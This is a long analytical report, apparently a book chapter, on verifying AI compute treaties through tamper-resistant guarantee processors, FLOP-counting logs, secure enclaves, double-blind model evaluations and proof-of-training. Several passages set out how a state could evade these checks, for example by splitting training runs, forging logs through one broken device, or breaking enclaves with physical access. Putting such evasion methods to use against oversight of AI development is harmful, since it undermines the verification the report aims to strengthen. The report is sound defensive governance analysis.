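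The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the case. A guarantee processor gives the decryption key only to devices on a declared list, so the prover cannot secretly add more chips to a training run. The encryption takes little compute. Petrie and Aarne allow 75 operations per byte, and an Nvidia H100 chip's fastest links carry 9 × 10^11 bytes a second. That comes to 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or about 3% of what the chip can do.

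Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip itself would make it hardest to tamper with. But manufacturers might need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A quicker option is to replace the network card, which connects the chips in a server to the rest of the data centre. Network cards already have programmable processors, and Amazon uses its own cards. However, traffic on the direct links between neighbouring chips does not pass through the network card, so the case would have to enclose all the chips that share those links, or the device would need another way to follow the data.

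The guarantee processor should also check the AI chip's arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chip contains 192 similar computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of them. It could then recompute randomly chosen pieces of the job and compare the results with those in the AI chip's memory. Half a percent of the AI chip's speed would be enough, but that is still far beyond a 1970s processor.

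The states therefore need a reason to trust a modern chip. One method is to pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the published design. Another is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture, because their regular structure may make a physical alteration easier to spot. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers, running the same program on all of them and accepting any answer that at least two of them produce. The United States and China could supply one each, but they would still have to agree on who made the third.

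### Counting to 10^25

In the running example, one chip would need about 790 years to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A device that monitored only its own chip would therefore never raise an alarm, so the devices have to combine their counts.

In a method Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then gives the new session an identification number and starts counting from zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log listing every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each. The receiving device merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for any session that appears in both.

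Logging each chip's work as a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would return a count of 3,000, which already includes A's work, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly total 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering the whole site would be about three megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes the chips exchange.

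If a thousand chips began a secret training run, their logs would soon list all thousand sessions, and their total compute would pass 10^25 FLOP after 289 days. The devices would then not sign a receipt certifying that the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and resuming a month later would not reset the total, because the log stays with the saved weights.

The prover might remove the log and reload the weights as if they were ordinary training data. The device would treat anything without a log as external data and record its hash and size. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect such data and vouch for it, or that the device could refuse it until its hash had been on record for, say, three months.

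Using the whole example site, a prover could assemble a 10^26 FLOP model from ten pieces of just under 10^25 FLOP, each taking 2.9 days. The nine 90-day delays between pieces would stretch the job from 29 days to about 840. But every piece would still get a clean receipt, so the delays wouldn't expose the violation. Only the auditor's inspection enforces the rule as written, and it requires someone to look at samples of the prover's data.

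The count can also miss work whose results the chips never pass on, such as failed attempts to generate artificial training data. A developer could also train several specialist networks separately and combine them afterwards. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), acknowledges that devices would have no straightforward way to recognise such a network as part of a larger system. At the example site, 20 specialists of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would add up to 1.8 × 10^26 without any crossing the threshold. The report predicts that the smaller networks would perform worse, which would limit the benefit of cheating this way, but it offers no measurements.

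A treaty also needs evidence that no computation has gone unreported. The devices could provide this by accounting for all the site's capacity, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, including idle time. They could then reduce thousands of receipts to one signed sentence, which the prover would read before sending it abroad. The prover would still have to ensure that the signatures could not carry hidden messages of the kind Simmons discovered in the missile-counting scheme.

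### Who approves a new rule

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not remain useful for long, so the states would need a way to change it on devices already in use. In the flexHEG design, a device installs a new program only if at least k of n named states have signed it. The device hashes the program and checks each signature against its list of public keys, ignoring duplicates and signatures from unlisted keys. The states could require fewer signatures for changing a number within an agreed range than for replacing the whole program. An update could also change the list of states.

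If the devices only verify, updates can be voluntary, because each signed report identifies the set of rules the device applied. Enforcement requires more pressure to update, and Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire after, say, three months and specify the oldest program a device may run. The guarantee processor would stop the AI chip when its licence expired. The prover could bring in new licences on any storage medium, so the data centre would not need an internet connection.

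If n states take part and k must sign a change, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. With five states and a threshold of four, any two can block a change. If the licences also need four signatures, the same two states can stop every chip within three months by not signing. Neither possible threshold works well for a treaty between only the United States and China. Requiring both signatures would let either state shut down both fleets, while requiring one would let either state rewrite the rules alone.

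The interim report by Petrie and colleagues proposes a fallback that no state could revoke. A chip without a licence could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. This reduces the danger of a shutdown, but if someone later found a security flaw in the fallback program, the signing states could not repair it without the users' cooperation.

### How a case detects a drill

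The case has to detect an attacker before they can reach the device's private key. Designers often embed a long, thin conductor in the walls, folded back and forth so closely that drilling a useful hole would probably damage it. A circuit measures the conductor's resistance, which rises with its length and falls with its thickness. A cut stops the current, and if the attacker first solders a bridge around the place to be drilled, the path becomes shorter and the resistance falls.

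Other meshes measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the size of the tracks, the distance between them and the material in the gap, so a needle that passes between two tracks without touching either can still change the reading.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a different approach, in which a transmitter inside a closed case emits radio waves and a receiver records how the contents and walls alter them. Opening the case or inserting a probe changes the received signal and sets off an alarm. The method is attractive for servers because it might work even if the case has air holes, although Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests used only metal probes.

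Some attacks leave the walls intact, so the device also needs sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltage and temperature. Chilled memory keeps its contents longer after losing power, which could give an attacker time to read a key that should be gone. If each sensor can trigger the response on its own, an attacker cannot disable the system by disabling one sensor.

Most tamper-responding devices keep their keys in memory that needs constant power, and a battery maintains that power during shipping and outages. When a sensor detects tampering, the device overwrites the key or cuts power to the memory, within milliseconds if the design is good. The battery must also power the sensors, or an attacker could unplug the device before drilling into it.

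A physically unclonable function, or PUF, can remove the need for a battery. It produces a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce exactly. If the walls contain the mesh, the device can measure the mesh each time it starts and calculate the key from the result. No key exists to steal while the power is off, and drilling a hole in the wall would change the measurements and therefore the key.

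A PUF can take seconds to generate its key, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device, and once the device has rebuilt the key, a laser probe might read it from the circuits that hold it. Losing the key prevents future use of the AI chip only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts. If that is firmware shared by all chips of the same model, one leaked copy could make every device that had lost its key usable again.

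The heat of AI chips creates a further difficulty. The interim report calculates that carrying 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres through two centimetres of copper would require a temperature difference of 42°C. Plastic, a common base for sensor meshes, conducts heat about 2,000 times less well, so even a film a tenth of a millimetre thick would need a difference of more than 400°C. An ordinary mesh therefore cannot lie between the chip and its cooler. The case must also contain the cooler and let the heat out through its walls. Engineers could seal a loop of liquid inside the case and pass the heat to a second loop outside, or make part of the wall from metal foam that lets air through and monitor the foam's shape by radio.

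### What engineers have built

Banks and governments have used sealed security modules for decades. The American standard for them, FIPS 140, has four levels. At level 4, a module must detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction, erase its keys immediately, and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

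In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, through a flaw in its software, without opening the case. Even a perfect enclosure would likewise do little to protect a guarantee processor with a faulty program, and flexHEG's program would be much more complicated than a bank module's, since it would have to follow training across thousands of chips.

The best modules also depend partly on secrecy, as their makers publish little about how the sensors work. FlexHEG needs an open design so that rival states can trust it, but openness would also give attackers the plans. Nobody has shown that an enclosure can stay as hard to break into once its design is public.

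The German research envelope B-TREPID, presented in 2018, is evidence that a device can work without a battery. It wraps a circuit board in a fine mesh of electrodes. Each time the device starts, its electronics check the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measure its capacitances and use them to rebuild the key that unlocks the firmware. The team made and measured a set of these envelopes, which were for small embedded electronics that give off far less heat than an AI server.

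Some products do less than detect tampering and erase their data. Entrust's *Physical Security* explains that its nShield Edge, a small security module, has epoxy resin around its electronics to resist tampering and a seal on the outside to reveal it. Petrie and Aarne think that such tamper evidence would be enough for a treaty that involves only verification, if inspectors regularly examined the seals and cameras watched the racks. They accept that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but argue that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed would be difficult.

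The evidence for AI hardware is much thinner. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report described a proof of concept made from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, and said the device would not meet all the security requirements. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. A hiring notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong claims the company's product prevents changes to AI chips even at the nanometre scale. The notice gives no test results, so it is evidence of commercial interest more than of security.

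### Erase, disable or destroy

Erasing the keys is the mildest response to tampering, because the AI chip survives. Petrie and Aarne also describe ways to disable the chip permanently. Capacitors could send a voltage surge through it, which would work on existing hardware. Alternatively, a manufacturer could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through a new chip. An antifuse is a tiny gap that becomes a permanent connection under high voltage. Once the device had closed these gaps, the chip would no longer work. The interim report leaves open whether an attacker could quickly repair the antifuses with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits.

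Physical destruction would be harder to reverse. A small electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite (a mixture of fine powders that burns at very high temperature) on the chip's surface. Explosive charges like those in the Las Vegas tests would serve the same purpose. Either method would put hazardous material in a building full of expensive equipment.

| Response | What an attacker would find | Cost of a false alarm |
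|---|---|---|
| Key erasure | A working chip that cannot sign reports or decrypt stored data | An inspection, a new key and a gap in the reports |
| Electrical disabling | A chip with damaged or blocked circuits | A new AI chip |
| Burning or explosion | The remains of a chip | A new AI chip, and possibly repairs to its surroundings |

Heat, vibration or a failed battery could cause a false alarm. AI chips get hot enough that they may upset the sensors' calibration, and vibration from fans and pumps could disturb a mesh or a radio fingerprint. A failed battery is worse because the device cannot safely ignore it. In the interim report's design, losing both outside power and the battery triggers the response. The memo suggests a circuit that uses electricity to hold back the nanothermite, so any complete loss of power would ignite it. This would defeat an attacker who drained the battery, but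 it would also burn the chip if the battery died in a warehouse.

If each of the example site's 100,000 devices raised one false alarm a century, there would be about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If the devices only erased their keys and inspectors took ten days to restore each one, about 27 chips would lack valid reports at any time. Even if the prover could use all of these chips for secret training, they would do about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, or 3% of the threshold, which the verifier could tolerate.

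Disabling the chips would be much more expensive. The site would lose 1% of them each year, or about 5% over five years. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that operators might accept a 5% cost increase to satisfy regulations, or up to 20% with strong political support. False alarms alone could therefore account for the entire 5%.

Assuming an even failure rate is also optimistic, because a broken cooling system could overheat a whole hall at once. If the heat set off 10,000 devices, erasing themselves would lead to weeks of inspections, while disabling their chips would destroy a tenth of the site's computing power.

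Better sensors might reduce false alarms. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that did so by learning to tell normal conditions from known attacks, and by having several levels of response and a way to recover. But the researchers also had to defend the system against attackers who try to mislead its learning algorithm. In a sealed audit, taking longer to decide whether an alarm is real also gives an attacker more time to reach the key.

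A prover could also exploit false alarms. If the guarantee processor stores months of records that only its own key can decrypt, the prover could destroy this evidence by shaking or overheating the case to trigger erasure of the key. The verifier would therefore need regular receipts and a frequent "all OK" signal from each device, so that erasing the key could conceal only a short period.

### A switch in a rival's data centre

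In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to work separately from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This is a sensible precaution against a hacked update that makes every device destroy its chip. The signing states could still use the licence system to stop the chips without destroying them. The separation also offers little protection from a saboteur who gets into the building and turns off the cooling.

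A hidden flaw would be harder to rule out. A state that helped design or manufacture the devices could include a signal or timer that shut the chips down in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne consider a device that introduces small errors, making a rival's training fail for no obvious reason. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. The guarantee processor would be well placed for this kind of sabotage because all the data passes through it.

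A rival could use the device as a weapon against its host, more easily if the device can disable chips. A design that only verifies and erases keys gives the rival less to exploit. It would still be dangerous if only these devices could decrypt the host's models, because mass erasure would then lock the host out of them. Concern about this kind of control is also behind Chinese objections to shut-off features in American chips.

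Enforcement might not bind the strongest states for long. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by making new ones without the device. Automatic shutdown would work best against states that have to buy their chips from others, but the treaty's main purpose is to restrain states that could eventually make their own replacements.

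### A state with its own laboratory

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks total about 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of fitting the parts together. If development went smoothly, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise, the project would have to wait for chip manufacturers to build the system into new products. Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready by 2027, which now looks very ambitious, so that companies could install them during the expected boom in data-centre construction. Software for the secure enclaves in existing chips could arrive sooner, but they do not expect it to withstand a sophisticated attacker with free access to the hardware.

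Neither estimate shows whether the seal would hold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open challenges. The flexHEG researchers wrote in their 2024 interim report that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. They became more pessimistic, and by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise" them, at an unknown cost per device. A state could also practice the attack on its own devices.

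The authors reply that an imperfect seal is enough if, together with surprise inspections, intelligence services and rewards for whistleblowers, it makes cheating not worthwhile. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that made violations less worthwhile through inspections. This is a poor example because the convention has no system of routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme in breach of it.

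A better argument for these processors is that a cheat might have to open many of them. If opening each one carried a 1% risk of discovery, a state that wanted to free 1,000 chips from a rule enforced on each chip would have a 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, chance of not being caught.

One broken device might be enough to defeat FLOP counting. Suppose the prover extracted a single signing key, stopped a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and passed the weights through the broken device. That device could attach a false log showing almost no previous computation, and the intact devices would accept it and restart their count from near zero. The transfer would take minutes, and the prover could repeat it whenever the count neared the threshold. Petrie and Aarne recognise that a compromised device could send false data to others. Their proposed record of all computations and transfers might reveal this,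 since the intact devices would have recorded a very large file entering the broken one, but that record needs more research than any other part of their plan.

A second reply concerns the incentive to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how the technology could support agreements between states. The overview summarises the paper's simple model, in which an agreement holds if early detection limits a cheating state to a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is not worth much more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which makes it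 almost exactly as attractive as complying.

The result depends on what governments believe. A leader who thought victory was worth three times as much as the present balance would expect cheating to be worth twice as much as keeping the agreement. A better seal would help only if it shortened the cheater's head start and so reduced the 75%.

Petrie and colleagues accept that early devices would need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are. This brings back some of the access that the sealed case was meant to replace. The design also leaves both states dependent on a complex chip that neither can fully examine. The method in *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) is meant to avoid that dependence.

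## Secure enclaves in chips already on sale

Nobody has finished building a flexHEG device, but data centres can already buy a simpler kind of sealed computer. Intel and AMD make server processors with secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), and Nvidia has offered one in its AI chips since the H100. They are sold mainly to companies that rent computers and do not want the owner to read their data. Early enclaves had little memory and ran only specially written software. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. Ordinary AI programs can therefore run inside them with few changes.

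### One audit, step by step

Suppose two states want to know whether a declared training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. They first agree on a program that reads the run's records, adds up the FLOP and returns one answer. Both sides read the source code, convert it into a file a computer can run, and hash that file. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) want this conversion to be reproducible, so that everyone who starts from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Otherwise, the hash would show only that the enclave was running some fixed program, not that it was the program both sides had read.

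The machine then starts up in layers, from its lowest-level software to the operating system and finally the audit program. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, so changing any layer alters the measurements. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys for the session. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the session's public key, using a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

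Before sending any data, each state gives the enclave a random number to include in the report, so that the prover can't replay an old one. Each state checks the number, the certificate and the measurements for itself. The prover then sends its training records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The verifier can add its own secret, such as a list of test questions. The processor encrypts the enclave's working memory with a temporary key, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. When the program finishes, it signs "below" or "above" with the session's private key and shuts down, and the chip discards the memory key.

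A developer may also want to hide part of its code. Trask and colleagues note that secret AI code consists of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. A checking tool can confirm that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the verifier's test questions, but it does not show that the hidden code runs the model honestly, because a program could produce misleading answers using only permitted operations.

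### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature is evidence that a genuine chip loaded the agreed software and that this software produced the answer, but not that the records were true or complete. Suppose the prover trains a model on the whole example site for ten days, using about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and submits the records of only the first two days. The program adds them up correctly, gets 6.9 × 10^24 and signs "below". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says a developer could likewise present a false or partial set of training data and nobody would be able to tell.

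Harack proposes that the hardware commit to the data while the original computation runs. The audit program could then reject records that the prover altered afterwards. It would still accept records that were already false when the hardware committed to them. Catching those requires a further check, such as repeating part of the training.

The training itself could also run inside enclaves, where the approved software would handle the real data and count the FLOP. But Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine on the same hardware. The first enclave could not detect it, because the isolation that protects the enclave also prevents it from observing the rest of the machine. Its reports would all be true, but they could miss a forbidden run, for which 1% of a large site's capacity is enough.

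A verifier could make this harder by requiring a chip to do a quick calculation on the model it is supposed to be holding. If the operator had replaced the model with other work, the chip could not reload the model in time to answer. Counters inside the processor could also improve the count by showing how hard the chip was working, but researchers have found that such counters can reveal secrets from inside an enclave.

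The measurements can also have gaps. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service and identified unmeasured settings as a major source of weaknesses. If the audit program read such a setting to decide whether to keep a log, a prover could turn the log off without changing the hash or breaking any cryptography.

### From five biology questions to a commercial model

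In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, piloted an enclave audit with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic played the owner of a secret model, and the institute the owner of a secret test. The model was actually GPT-2, which OpenAI had released years earlier, and the test was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

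A researcher wrote the evaluation program using a mock model and mock data. Staff on both sides then reviewed the program, along with rules on how it could use their files and who would receive the results. Once they had approved it, the enclave fetched the real files over encrypted connections, ran the model on the five rows, sent the output to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Two states could approve a program once and use it every day, but any software update would change the hash and require another review.

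The pilot tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Its participants acknowledged that they had not tried a large model or a group of linked enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips might reveal how a developer's system works. They had also let the researcher see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A later post, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. Harack writes that the approach could be applied at scale today, but the pilot is poor evidence for this because it was not run at scale.

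In 2026, Google and several partners ran a test with real secrets, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts, looking for content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

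The protection was less complete in practice than on paper. Google's engineers could not replace all the proprietary parts of the code that ran Gemini, so some of it was neither inspected nor restricted to the list of permitted operations. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system, because building it required private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators relied partly on the company they were testing. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. A rival state would have good reason to refuse, since that code might copy its test questions out of the enclave.

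Both projects tested finished models without examining the records of a training run, and neither tested the largest models. The H100 in Google's test has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take at least 13 such chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said enclave evaluations would need to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier systems. In the Gemini report, Trask and colleagues put the added computation at less than 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle. That figure is plausible for one chip, but a frontier model would need a cluster of linked enclaves, which they leave to future work.

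### Lucid Computing's yes or no

Lucid Computing, a start-up incorporated in Delaware in December 2024, wants to check AI chips while they are running. According to Free Times, its software runs inside enclaves on the chips, confirms whether a chip is training or running a specific model, and gives outsiders a yes-or-no answer. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, says the design protects trade secrets and users' privacy. Free Times gives no test results, and Lucid's documents support a narrower claim.

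Lucid Computing's documentation page *Private Alpha* describes an early product that issues an "AI Passport", a signed certificate for an AI system in use. Another page, *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, says the hardware attests to a hash of the model's weights, among other things. If this works as described, a laboratory could show that the model now serving its customers is the one that passed a safety test. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), an investment newsletter, describes the lack of such proof as a real gap in present practice. But the hash can only identify a model the verifier already knows. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the verifier could not use it to tell a minor update from a secret new model.

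Showing that a chip is not training requires other evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to collect it from two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The operator will declare each job in a signed list, and a device in the cluster will compare the list with the servers' power use and network traffic. An enclave will attest which model is loaded. The institute's security team will then try to fool the system, using a plan that Lucid has not seen, and will publish the results even if the system fails. This is a better test than a demonstration by the company, but the undated post gives no results.

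Lucid aims to estimate an H100's computation from its power use to within 10%. At the example site, a 10% error in the same direction on every chip could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Errors that varied at random between chips would largely cancel out, so a shared bias, which a prover would try to create, matters more than the accuracy of any one meter.

Chips may contribute to training even if a check correctly finds that they did none. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives "only being used for inference" as an example of something states might want to verify. But a developer can have one model write millions of answers, which is only inference, and use the best of them to train another model elsewhere.

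Lucid Computing states that its system is not treaty-grade. The company does not know how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the system cannot check hardware outside the scheme. The company also runs a facility for testing power, network and physical checks, but its *ai infra field guide* calls the facility unsuitable for measuring the workloads of a whole cluster. The yes-or-no answer about training is therefore still only a claim for large data centres. Nexithon Technologies reports that Lucid closed a $13 million funding round in November 2026 and will spend some of it on a verification cluster.

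### The manufacturer's keys

All these checks end with a certificate from a chip manufacturer. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* shows customers how to check the evidence themselves, but they still have to trace the signatures back to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's certification key could certify a false chip key, then use that key to sign reports from an enclave that did not exist. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

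In their account of the Gemini test, Trask and colleagues reply that cheating would require the computers' operator and the chips' manufacturer to collude. This is a fair assumption for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but it weakens as cloud companies make their own chips, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes.

Under a treaty, the assumption would hold for only one side. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American. If China inspected an American data centre, the operator and the manufacturer would answer to the same government, which might order both to help it cheat. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre, the operator would be unlikely to get help from an American manufacturer. The American verifier could therefore trust the certificates more, but China would have to worry that the chips contained a hidden way to read its secrets.

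The states could run every audit twice, once on a chip from each country, and accept only matching answers. A false report would then require forging the answer on both chips. However, the prover would have to put its secrets into both, and a back door in either one would expose them.

The lowest layers of an enclave's software are closed, so outsiders have to trust the manufacturer about what they do. More open hardware might eventually help. Projects such as OpenTitan publish complete designs for security chips, and some open designs are already in commercial products, but buyers still cannot easily confirm that a factory followed the published design. Gloria Z also suggests deriving each chip's key from a PUF, as batteryless enclosures do, so that no manufacturer would need to install it, though someone would still have to record which keys belonged to genuine chips.

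### An owner with the machine in hand

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat the enclaves now on sale. The manufacturers say their products are not designed to resist such attacks. Gloria Z explains that enclaves were originally meant to keep out system administrators and other users of the same computer, and that data centres rely on cameras and locked cages to stop a dishonest employee. In a treaty audit, however, the prover controls those physical safeguards.

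In OpenMined's procedure, the host's only special power is to switch the machine off, but a host that can break the enclave can also sign false answers or read the other side's secrets. If the prover keeps the machine, the verifier cannot rely on the result, and the prover may read its test questions. The verifier could copy the prover's model if the machine is in the verifier's country.

The number of machines an attacker must break depends on the audit. An audit of training records may run on one computer, so breaking that computer could be enough. Live monitoring is harder to defeat if every listed chip must sign regular reports with its own key because, as with the flexHEG cases, an attacker would have to break many chips to hide many. Adding a tamper-responding case would make each attack more expensive, but it would remove the main advantage of enclaves, which is that data centres can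 already buy them.

### Companies first, rivals later

Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough to begin with for work of low or medium sensitivity, including commercial models, but warns that relying on them against a determined effort by the United States or China might be foolhardy. This division is sensible. A company that broke into an enclave during a safety test would gain some test questions but risk damaging its reputation, losing contracts and possibly being sued. Allied governments also have a relationship to lose. Between rivals, the enclave might hold a model that determines which state leads in AI, and each state would expect the other to spy.

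Companies and friendly governments are already moving in this direction. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, and Singapore's institute has taken part in one with Google. Gloria Z hopes commercial demand will also lay the foundations for a treaty. Apple, WhatsApp and Google use enclaves so users can check that the companies cannot read their messages to an AI system, and an auditor would make much the same check. To sell these services, companies have to make enclaves work across many chips and let outsiders examine software that contains trade secrets, both of which an international audit would also require.

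Commercial demand is less likely to solve the problems of keys and physical access, which matter most to rival states, because most customers can tolerate them. A person asking a chatbot for medical advice does not expect the cloud company to attack its own servers in a laboratory, and has no particular reason to distrust an American chip.

Rivals could still use enclaves where a leak would do limited damage. A state might let the other side test a model that its own companies already sell, or confirm that a public service was running an approved version. But a state would be least willing to put the weights of the models that a treaty would most need to control in an enclave.

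### The surveillance objection

Software that checks how people use AI could also be used to surveil them. A treaty might forbid certain uses of a permitted model, and enforcing this could mean scanning every conversation. Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy, whether for the sake of AI governance or under its guise, one of the worst ways such a system could fail.

She replies that enclaves could enforce rules without letting anyone read the conversations. A filter could examine each request inside the enclave, and a second private AI system could decide what to do with those it flagged. The inspectors would learn that the filter was running but would not see what anyone had written. The same method could verify that a government was not using AI to watch its own citizens.

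This answer protects better against secret copying of data than against an abusive rule. A filter that looks for criticism of the president would have just as valid a signature as one that looks for instructions to make nerve gas. Reading the source code would not rule out abuse if the filter was itself an AI model, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights everything it will flag. The timing and volume of traffic might also reveal who was using a service, even if the conversations stayed encrypted.

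Publishing every version of the filter would let outsiders test it and notice when a government changed the rules. It would also let anyone with a forbidden purpose try requests against the filter until one got through. If states kept the filter secret to prevent this, their citizens would have to trust software that only the two governments had examined.

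## Proving a training run by recomputation and by cryptography

An enclave can add up a prover's training records correctly and still sign a false answer, because it cannot check whether the records are true. The verifier can test them by repeating part of the training and comparing the result with the record, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation as described. Repetition already works on models with several billion parameters, and developers might accept the extra computation it requires. Proofs would let the verifier check a run without seeing any of it, but for the largest models they still take thousands of times too much computation to be practical.

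### A hash from the chip and a transcript from the prover

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the weights and updates it after every step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using these slices as evidence, and much of the later work builds on the idea. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip, copy the slice to the prover's own storage and keep a hash of the copy. The timing would be random so that the prover could not swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, read the hashes and ask the prover for the matching slices.

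A slice is a long list of numbers, and the verifier can't tell from it alone how much training produced it. But it is the almost exact result of one set of starting weights, data and settings. The prover would therefore have to account for each slice with a training transcript, including checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular points in the run. The verifier can tell from a genuine transcript whether the run broke the rules. If the transcript is fake, the verifier has to detect that the training it describes could not have produced the slice.

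Inspectors would need to check few chips. Suppose the prover at the example site spends a month taking a model from 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^25, using 9.6% of the site's capacity. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved will have at least one by the end of the month. A chip picked at random then has a 9.2% chance of holding an incriminating hash, and inspecting 24 chips catches the run with 90% probability. Snapshots from before the threshold don't prove a violation, because the prover might have stopped there. To catch the run as it reaches 10^25, the verifier could treat anything above half that amount as suspicious, which would require inspecting about 50 chips a month. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could look for runs of this size among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

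Shavit acknowledges several gaps. Inspectors would have to check each chip for signs of tampering. The firmware cannot easily determine which part of the memory holds weights, or whether the chip is training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. The largest gap is the lack of a test for invented transcripts. Shavit called such a test "proof-of-training-transcript" and defined what it would have to do, but left finding one as an open problem.

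### Forged checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, had already offered a weaker test, meant for disputes over who owns a model. The owner reveals the checkpoints. The verifier picks one, repeats the training up to the next and measures how far the new weights are from the recorded ones. Repeated runs rarely agree exactly, so the verifier accepts a small difference. The test was meant to make forging a record take at least as much computation as training the model.

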